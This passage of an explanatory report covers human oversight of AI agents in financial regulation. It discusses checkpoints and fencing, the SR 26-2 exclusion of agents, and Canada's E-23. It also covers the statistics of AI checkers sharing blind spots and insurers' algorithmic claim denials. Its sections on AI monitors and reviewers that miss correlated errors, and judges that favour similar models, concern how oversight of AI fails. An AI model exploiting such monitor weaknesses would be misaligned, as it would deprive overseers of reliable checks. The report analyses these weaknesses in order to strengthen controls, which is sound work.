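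The bank also has to make sure the agent can't skip that step. The simplest way is to withhold the submission tool. Safin and Balta also propose fencing, which limits what an agent can do with a tool it does have. For example, the bank could program its reporting software to reject any attempt by the agent to fill in the sign-off field or change an earlier quarter. This limit holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions, because the software enforces it.

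They also distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a fixed pause for human review, however good the agent's output looks. Escalation is when the agent stops and asks for help, for instance because its inputs conflict. An agent preparing the return might escalate a mortgage if the payments have fallen but the record shows no change in terms. Escalation is unlikely to catch a misread rule, because an agent that has overlooked a condition has no reason to ask about it. The bank therefore needs a checkpoint for the mapping as well as one before submission. Whenever the regulation, the mapping or the underlying model changes, someone should check the mapping against the regulation before the agent uses it.

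Safin and Balta illustrate their tactics with two public-sector systems. In the first, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every dispatch, but as accuracy improved they kept only escalation for low-confidence cases. They also decided against write staging, because the person who receives a misdirected document can notice the mistake. A bank can't rely on its supervisor to notice mistakes in a return, because the supervisor doesn't have the loan files, and the breach has already happened by the time it receives a false return.

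The second system is closer to the mapping problem. An agent translates the eligibility criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules and saves them to a database, without a person approving each one. A second stage then matches applicants to programmes. Applicants can correct the system's description of their project before the search, and the system flags cases where it can't confirm eligibility. But if the agent misread a criterion and still produced a clear rule, every affected applicant would get the same wrong answer, and few would know enough to object.

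Safin and Balta don't measure how many errors any of these tactics prevents, and they call for empirical tests. They also suggest that human approval may become unnecessary once a stronger model's error rate is low enough. That is reasonable for sorting mail, but less so for returns. A Call Report needs only four approvals a year, so removing them would save almost no work. Most of the work is in the checking before the signature, and without that checking the approval is only nominal review.

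### Citigroup's errors

Relying on human staff instead of AI also risks errors. In April 2024, for example, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Estrada (2025) summarises the Financial Times's account in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

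The wrong amount was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, so a simple upper limit would have stopped it. Two people let it through, and the second person's only task was to check. Citigroup said its detective controls had found the error promptly and its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. The bank reported the episode to the Federal Reserve and the OCC as a "near miss", according to CNBC's *Another 'near miss'*. Estrada reports that the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year.

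This was a mistake in a ledger, and Citigroup said it had nothing to do with its accounting controls. It is therefore evidence about second-person checks in general more than about returns. But in 2019 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined Citigroup's British operations £44 million over inaccurate and incomplete returns from 2014 to 2018. In 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for weaknesses in risk management, internal controls and data governance. In July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve added about $136 million in fines because the bank had made too little progress, particularly on data quality.

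The $81 trillion error was so large that someone noticed it the same day, and Citigroup says it cost the bank and the customer nothing. The errors and weak controls behind the fines were much less obvious and went on for years. Citigroup said the near miss underlined its efforts to eliminate manual processes and automate controls. Automation should prevent typing errors, but an AI agent that fills in returns from poor data will still produce unreliable ones.

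None of these cases gives a human error rate, because that would require knowing how many figures people got right. A bank that wants to compare an agent with its own staff has to measure both, ideally on the same past returns.

### How well language models do the work

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Most of the models it examines in detail got between 2.0% and 3.4% wrong after a second model re-marked their answers. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had 86 wrong answers (21%) under strict scoring but only 24 (5.9%) after re-marking. The marker, phi4-mini, is also a small model, so the re-marked figures depend on how well it judged the answers.

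If an agent had a 2% chance of getting each of 200 figures in a return wrong, and the errors were independent, only about one return in 57 would be free of errors. A test question isn't the same as a figure in a return, and automatic checks would catch some of the mistakes. But one type of error in the Indian test was using the wrong circular or missing that a newer one had replaced it. Automatic checks would be less likely to catch this, because figures based on an outdated rule can still add up.

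Models also make mistakes with dates. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests models on 11 families of rules for how banks treat their customers. It varies the harness, which is the software around a model that determines what it sees and who checks its work. In four of the five harnesses, the models got at least 93% of cases right in seven of the families, including 100% of those on identity verification and complaints. Most failures involved counting days or months. In one family, customers have 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, counted from the day after signing. The models got only 67–71% of these cases right, whichever harness they used.

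Adding an AI reviewer raised the share of correct cases from 68.8% to 87.5% on unauthorised transactions, where a thirteen-month limit applies, but left it at 66.7% on the withdrawal window. The paper suggests that the reviewer may have miscounted the days in the same way as the agent. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) concerns the same problem in the annual reports of American companies, where several models can agree on a wrong reading of a debt covenant (a condition that a lender attaches to a loan).

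This matters for returns because they contain many rules about dates. For example, under the American capital rules, a mortgage loses its 50% risk weight once payments are 90 days late. A bank can avoid miscounting by having ordinary software count the days and leaving only the interpretation to the model. It also shouldn't count agreement between two models as a second person's review, especially if both come from the same supplier.

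Some models are poor at finding errors even when that is their only task. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) covers 15 kinds of error in financial documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, found 7.5% of the errors. Its successor, Qwen3-8B, found 19% when it answered without first reasoning at length. Only 16% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would have to dismiss about five false alarms for each real error. Both models are far weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what a large bank could achieve. They are more relevant to a small firm that wants to run a cheap model on its own computers.

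Companies in many countries, and American banks in their Call Reports, file figures in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a machine-readable tag for what it measures. Choosing the tag is the part of the work most like putting a loan in the right row of a return. *FinTagging* (2025) splits tagging into two tasks, finding the figures in a document's text and tables and then matching each one to the right concept among more than 17,000 in the American accounting taxonomy. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier fine-tuned models struggled to tell very similar tags apart. Its system uses one model to describe the figure, retrieves tags with similar meanings and uses a second model to choose among them. A wrong choice between two similar tags is hard to detect automatically, because both are valid and the number itself is correct.

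### Supervisors' own agents

Supervisors are starting to use AI on the submissions they receive. In its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA said it had successfully tested generative AI for reviewing documents from firms and would start introducing it in authorisations and supervision. The FCA's chief executive said in a speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), that the regulator was exploring the use of agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, which produce a billion rows of data a day. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, uses software called Heimdall to read questionnaires about candidates for bank boards and flag points for its staff.

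The FCA's workload helps explain its interest in AI. It regulates roughly 35,500 firms and is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The additional businesses are mostly law and accountancy firms, and the transfer should start in late 2028.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* recommends that the regulator build an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this could include agents that triage firms' submissions. On a four-level scale, the review proposes that the FCA develop AI to the "consultant" and "approver" levels but not to the "observer" level. According to TLT, another law firm, a consultant compares options and recommends one, an approver prepares an action for a person to authorise,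 and an observer acts continuously within agreed limits while a person monitors it.

In October 2026 Rathi described a similar division of work. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that, according to a draft speech, agents could review cases, combine returns and intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. People would still make the difficult judgements, such as whether AI had manipulated a market. The draft gave no timetable.

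An agent that only recommends still has considerable influence if it ranks the files, because staff may never reach those at the bottom. As with closed alerts at a bank, a false return that the agent passes is likely to go unnoticed unless the FCA re-examines a sample of the low-ranked returns.

A bank's agent and its supervisor's agent might also misread a rule in the same way, particularly if they run on the same model. The FCA's *The Mills Review* warns of "correlated model behaviour" across firms and recommends that the FCA develop its own ability to assess AI models, so that it doesn't rely solely on assessments by firms and suppliers. Correlated behaviour is also a concern when a supervisor chooses its own model, because the supervisor's queries are a more useful check if they come from a different reading of the rules.

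How a firm can contest a mistake depends on how far the case has gone. Before the FCA fines a firm or refuses its application, it must normally issue a warning notice and allow at least 14 days for a response. If the FCA goes ahead, the firm can take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. In urgent cases the FCA can impose restrictions that take effect immediately, so the firm can challenge them only afterwards. These procedures don't apply to a query or to a high place in an agent's ranking. The firm can answer with its records, or complain to the FCA and then to an independent complaints commissioner, but it may not know that an agent selected its file. A firm with a good record of how it arrived at each figure can much more easily show that the agent was wrong.

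The FCA is also removing three regular returns and testing automated data feeds from firms, which it expects to make its information more timely and reliable. A feed could leave much less time to correct errors. Staff have weeks to find an error in the draft of a quarterly return. If data go to the supervisor as soon as the bank's systems produce them, there may be no draft, and the bank will have to check the mapping before it switches on the feed.

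## Validating models, and the American guidance that leaves out AI agents

A bank that checks an agent's mapping before switching on a data feed is doing something close to model validation. Banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and score customers. In 2011, American regulators first issued joint guidance on validating these models. In April 2026 they replaced it with a version that leaves out AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content.

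### How a bank validates a model

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which took effect in April, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A bank might use all three to validate a model that estimates each mortgage applicant's chance of defaulting within two years.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. If the developers used loans from 2012 to 2019, when American house prices were rising, the data include few borrowers who owed more than their house was worth. A validator can notice this before anyone defaults. For models too complex to assess from their theory, the guidance suggests comparing them with other models or estimating how much each input affects the score.

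Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 40 of them should have defaulted. If 62 did, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap that large would arise less than one time in 1,000, unless something such as a recession hit many borrowers at once. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still suits its use, for example after the bank starts lending through brokers who bring in different customers.

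These checks happen at different times. If the bank makes 1,000 mortgages a month, it will have made about 24,000 more by the time the first month's loans are two years old, so outcomes analysis on new loans is a detective control with a long delay. Tests on past borrowers come sooner, but they share any gaps in the old data. The design review is probably the only check that can catch a flaw like the missing years of falling prices before it does harm. Validation generally comes before first use, although the guidance allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent. In that case, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

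All of this depends on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. They need enough expertise to find flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank that the developers have to respond.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly wrote the 2011 guidance, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, validation was mainly a job for people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. SR 11-7 set no numerical pass mark for a model.

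The three agencies replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The agencies now put less weight on who validates a model. They wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

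The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models. How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with the size of the business it affects. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

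The guidance is not binding. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

A footnote in the American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that a bank's general risk management should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are not exempt from risk management and that the general expectations for banks still apply to them.

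Because of the exclusion, the guidance can cover only part of a single process. In the software that handles the café's cash deposits, for example, a fixed rule that flags deposits above a set sum isn't a "model" under SR 26-2, because it involves no statistical theory. If a statistical program scores how unusual the deposits are, it is a model, and the bank should validate it. An agent that then reads the alert and recommends closing it falls outside the guidance, though it may have the most influence on whether anyone files a report. SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents even at First National Bank of Omaha, which is just large enough to be among the banks the agencies had in mind.

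The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems. The general guidance now covers conventional monitoring models.

### Why agents are hard to validate

The agencies had some reason to treat agents separately, since each part of validation is harder with an agent. A scoring model has a known list of inputs and a formula or program that combines them. If an agent is built on a supplier's language model, the validator usually can't inspect the training data, and the agent's own explanations may be misleading.

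Validators can check a credit model against whether borrowers repaid or defaulted, but they often cannot find out whether an alert was closed correctly. Outcomes analysis may therefore be impossible for an agent that handles alerts, and validators then have to compare its decisions with those of experienced investigators.

An agent can also respond differently to the same file each time it runs. If it wrongly closes a particular file on 5% of its attempts, a single test run will probably miss the error. A validator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and would have to repeat them after each update.

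Planted cases, repeated runs and permanent random sampling can still test a system even if nobody understands how it works inside. But these methods require a bank to test actions as well as estimates, while SR 26-2 defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates".

### Room for better rules, or no standard

On a favourable reading, the exclusion avoids fixing rules too early. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology moves so fast, but argues that banks must still face up to the risks. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can manage with what they have, which includes some tools for making sure that AI systems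 operate safely.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that oversight should match how AI is used. She said in July that practices suited to large institutions with complex AI were not appropriate for small ones with simple uses, according to *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026). She was discussing a draft report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that sets out 12 sound practices for adopting AI. An agent that drafts internal emails shouldn't need the kind of validation file a credit model does, but a rule that treated all agents alike might require one.

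American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that small errors in classification can persist and grow until they threaten the financial system. In the early 2000s, for example, the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as similarly safe, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of a complicated pool of mortgage securities. The essay predates SR 26-2, but the same worry applies to the label "agentic AI", which is just as broad and covers both an agent that looks up a customer's address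 and one that denies loans.

Including AI agents in SR 26-2 would have filled little of the gap that critics rightly see, because banks can depart from the guidance without criticism and it sets no acceptable error rate for any model. Leaving agents out means banks lose a shared expectation that someone independent will test the system before use. That loss matters more because the OCC and FDIC have also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A missing validation is at first a failure of process, and its financial effects may take years to appear.

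In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. The request would only collect views, so new guidance would take longer. One proposal from 2026 would fill the gap in the guidance with a reliability profile for each agent.

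### What examiners now ask

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September the umbrella group of state supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

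The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name is misleading because the OCC uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for the technologies that American law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

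In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the agency the bank transfers to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits questions of delegation better than SR 26-2, which bases a model's risk on its assumptions, complexity, data, size and purpose, and doesn't list autonomy as a factor.

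According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, which corresponds to acting with approval. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right level of human involvement may depend on how reversible the action is and how many actions the system takes.

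The second arrangement can fail when there are too many alerts. If an agent closes 600 an hour, one person watching it has six seconds for each. That person can stop the agent when the overall pattern looks wrong, such as a sudden jump in closures, but can't judge the café's file. The OCC's distinction helps only if the bank also states which errors the person watching could realistically notice.

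The OCC is cautious about validation. It says some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for agents, and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the consequences of the use and how fast the system changes. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Almost every suggestion uses "may" or "could", and the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Examiners have better questions to ask than they had in April, but no specific standard to cite if a bank's answer is poor.

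### Brokers, and Canada's approach

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokerage firms, included AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. Among the risks, it listed agents that act without human validation and approval, agents that exceed the authority their user intended, and chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new legal duties, but unlike SR 26-2, it identifies the lack of human approval as a risk.

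Canada has gone further by keeping AI under its ordinary rules for models. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions must rate the risk of each model, and the qualitative factors include its level of autonomy, complexity, business use and effects on customers. The rating determines how much scrutiny the model receives.

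Suppose two insurers use the same AI system on the same claims, but the first lets it only suggest payments to a claims handler, while the second lets it make them. Under E-23, the second insurer has a reason to give the system a higher risk rating and validate it more thoroughly. But autonomy is only one factor, and the guideline has no formula for weighting it, so a firm could still give an autonomous agent a low rating if it thinks the sums are small. E-23 also relies mainly on rating and reviewing the system as a whole, while Singapore's guidelines focus more on checks at the moment an agent acts.

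### Agents that validate models

Banks can also use AI agents to validate models. In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) created two teams of agents, one to build models and one to check them, and kept a person involved. The checking team has separate agents for reviewing the documentation, replicating the model, assessing its conceptual soundness, analysing its outcomes and writing the report. The researchers demonstrated both teams on data about credit card fraud, credit card approvals and the credit risk of loan portfolios.

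These examples show that agents can carry out the steps of a validation, but not how many flaws they would miss, which probably differs by step. Replication should catch a coding mistake or a result the developers misreported, because the rebuilt model will give different numbers. It won't catch a flaw in the data if the agent rebuilds the model from the same data. In the mortgage example, an agent could reproduce the score perfectly and confirm that it fits loans from 2012 to 2019, but somebody would still have to ask what happens when house prices fall.

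An AI agent validating a model can run hundreds of tests that a human team would never have time for, and repeat them whenever the model changes. A bank could use it to notice sooner when a model goes wrong. But a long list of passed tests may mainly reflect which tests the agent selected.

SR 26-2 covers the mortgage model but not the agent that validates it, so a bank might conclude that the model is sound using a tool that nobody has validated. The guidance does address this problem by describing effective challenge as the work of "individuals" with expertise, independence and standing. An agent may have the expertise, but it has no standing to make a developer change anything, so a person has to take responsibility for its findings. Its independence depends on what it shares with the people and systems it checks.

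Certavixx Technologies argues in a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board that effective challenge is "quietly dissolved" if an AI checker shares models, data or dependencies with the system it evaluates. The firm does not measure this effect, but simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 30% still get through. For the cases in between, let m be each checker's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. Then

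share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation (ρ) | Share that both miss | Out of 200 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 39 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 52 |
| 1 | 30% | 60 |

A weaker second checker can be the better choice if it tends to miss different errors from the first. If the first checker misses 30% of errors, adding one that independently misses half leaves 15% undetected. Adding one that misses only 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves about 20% undetected.

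Two checkers can miss the same flaws even if they have never had any contact. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 55%. Each checker then misses 30% overall. About 15% of flaws escape both, well above the 9% expected if their misses were independent, because a flaw that one checker misses is likely to be a hard one. This applies to human validators too, so 9% is an optimistic benchmark for any pair.

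Adding more copies of a checker soon stops helping. If every agent built on a certain model misses the same 20% of flaws, using a hundred of them will still miss that 20%.

When two checkers find the same flaws, their agreement can hide how many they both missed. One way to estimate the total number of flaws is to multiply the numbers each checker found and divide by the number both found. If a model has 100 flaws and two independent checkers each find 70, they will have about 49 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 100. If both find the same 70, the estimate is 70, and the bank would conclude that no flaws remain when 30 do.

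The evidence suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

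The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it isn't the ρ in the formula. Its effect on a bank depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose a second model answers each question from scratch and a person reviews every disagreement. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, then 30% of the first model's errors produce no disagreement. The half is an invented number, and a bank would have to measure the actual share on its own work.

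Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would explain, and found that the overlap grows as models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. For a validator, this is worse than shared mistakes alone, because the judge can also overrate a similar model's work.

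Both papers used models more than a year old and tested them mostly on general questions rather than on bank models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they may share fewer errors in total even if a larger fraction of their errors overlap. The AI reviewer failed to improve the results on withdrawal periods, which suggests that the problem can also arise in financial work.

Choosing a different supplier for the validating agent is sensible, but the finding about accurate models suggests that it will not be enough. Changing the method or the evidence makes a larger difference. For the mortgage model, the bank could give the agent loan data from 2007 to 2010, when house prices fell sharply, or compare the mortgage model's scores with those of a much simpler model. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic. A human validator can start from the model's purpose and list its likely flaws before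 reading the agent's report, since seeing the agent's conclusions first could narrow the search.

The bank can then test how well the two checks work together. It takes copies of its models and inserts 100 known flaws, such as a reversed sign, a sample that omits rejected applicants or an input that reveals the outcome in advance. It gives the copies to both checkers separately and counts the flaws that neither finds. If each misses about 30, the second check is worth having when only nine or ten of those are missed by both, but it adds little when 28 are.

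## Reviewing insurance claims and relying on appeals to correct errors

Customers can catch a health insurer's errors, which they can't do when a bank closes an alert or validates a model. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test gets a letter and has a reason to object. If enough patients appealed, an insurer could perhaps use software that often makes mistakes and correct them afterwards, but very few American patients appeal.

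### How an insurer decides a claim

An insurer may decide whether to pay for treatment before, during or after it. Before a planned operation, the hospital often has to ask for prior authorisation. During a long stay in a nursing facility, the insurer periodically checks whether the patient still needs to be there. After a routine blood test, the insurer simply receives the bill.

Staff or software first check that the policy covers the patient and that the treatment fits the diagnosis. A nurse screens the doubtful cases. A medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, then decides whether the treatment was medically necessary. If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient can appeal, usually to the insurer first and later to an independent reviewer. Software can match treatments to diagnoses, recommend a decision, prepare refusals for a doctor to sign, or pay a claim without involving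 anyone.

An insurer can breach two duties when it refuses a claim. The contract requires it to pay for covered care, and many states also require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. An insurer that skips this review breaches the second duty when it refuses the claim, even if the refusal was correct. A successful appeal gets the bill paid, but it doesn't change the fact that no doctor reviewed the claim before the refusal.

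### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures that it accepts for particular illnesses. An algorithm flags claims that don't match the list. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

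Internal records seen by the reporters show that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it can automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, but told the reporters that no doctor or nurse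 reviews those claims.

If the reporting is right, the doctors' signatures were review in name only, and the algorithm in effect decided claims on its own. The evidence comes from documents and interviews, not from a court's findings, and doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, wrote in September that Cigna was still fighting the case (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

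PxDx also changed which claims were worth refusing. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It added the test after estimating that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a proper review had cost $300 a claim, reviewing them all would have cost more than $5 million. A rule that makes doctors open every file would therefore catch mistakes and also make many small refusals uneconomic.

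### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns much more expensive care, the weeks in a nursing facility that a patient may need after a hospital stay. The patients are members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. nH Predict is a prediction tool rather than an AI agent, and it estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing them with similar earlier patients. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the tool predates the boom in AI agents, and expects more disputes as insurers adopt agents.

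The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's summary, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The table lists the main allegations, the company's position and the status of each allegation.

| Allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Position in court |
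| --- | --- | --- |
| The company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide coverage | Only doctors refuse coverage, and they don't rely on the tool | Undecided |
| Staff had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk dismissal | Denies this | Undecided, but the company must disclose records on staff incentives |
| Appeals reverse over 90% of refusals | Denies this | Undecided |
| After a successful appeal, the company immediately issues a new refusal | Denies this | Undecided, though the court assumed it was true when it let the case continue |

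In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group gives its account of how its subsidiary naviHealth reviews care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the case. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help schedule their reviews, though they make the final decision on dates.

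Even on this account, the tool could influence refusals. Suppose it leads a coordinator to review a patient on day 17 instead of day 24. A doctor may then find that the patient no longer qualifies, and coverage ends a week earlier than it otherwise would have. The doctor has read the file and made the decision, but the tool's estimate has still affected the outcome. Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Such a target would give staff a reason to follow the estimate, regardless of who signs the refusal.

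The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

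In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back as far as 2017, including records of how its AI review board oversaw nH Predict. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data. The judge did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but stricter doctors could have produced the same rise, and the increase doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

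The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid, because their premiums were meant to buy a review process they didn't get. This is the plaintiffs' main theory of damages, and it doesn't depend on any refusal being wrong. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September a judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence.

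No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided claims. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and says that the case is unsuitable for a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may change because the judge asked both sides in September to propose extensions.

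### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 1% of the patients appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. Ten patients appeal and nine get their money, which leaves 991 errors uncorrected. In the formula from the start of this report, the chance of detection d is 1% and the chance of correction c is 90%, so appeals prevent only 0.9% of the failures.

The table repeats the calculation with other appeal rates, keeping the 90% success rate.

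| Share of patients who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 2 | 998 |
| 1% | 9 | 991 |
| 5% | 45 | 955 |
| 12% | 108 | 892 |

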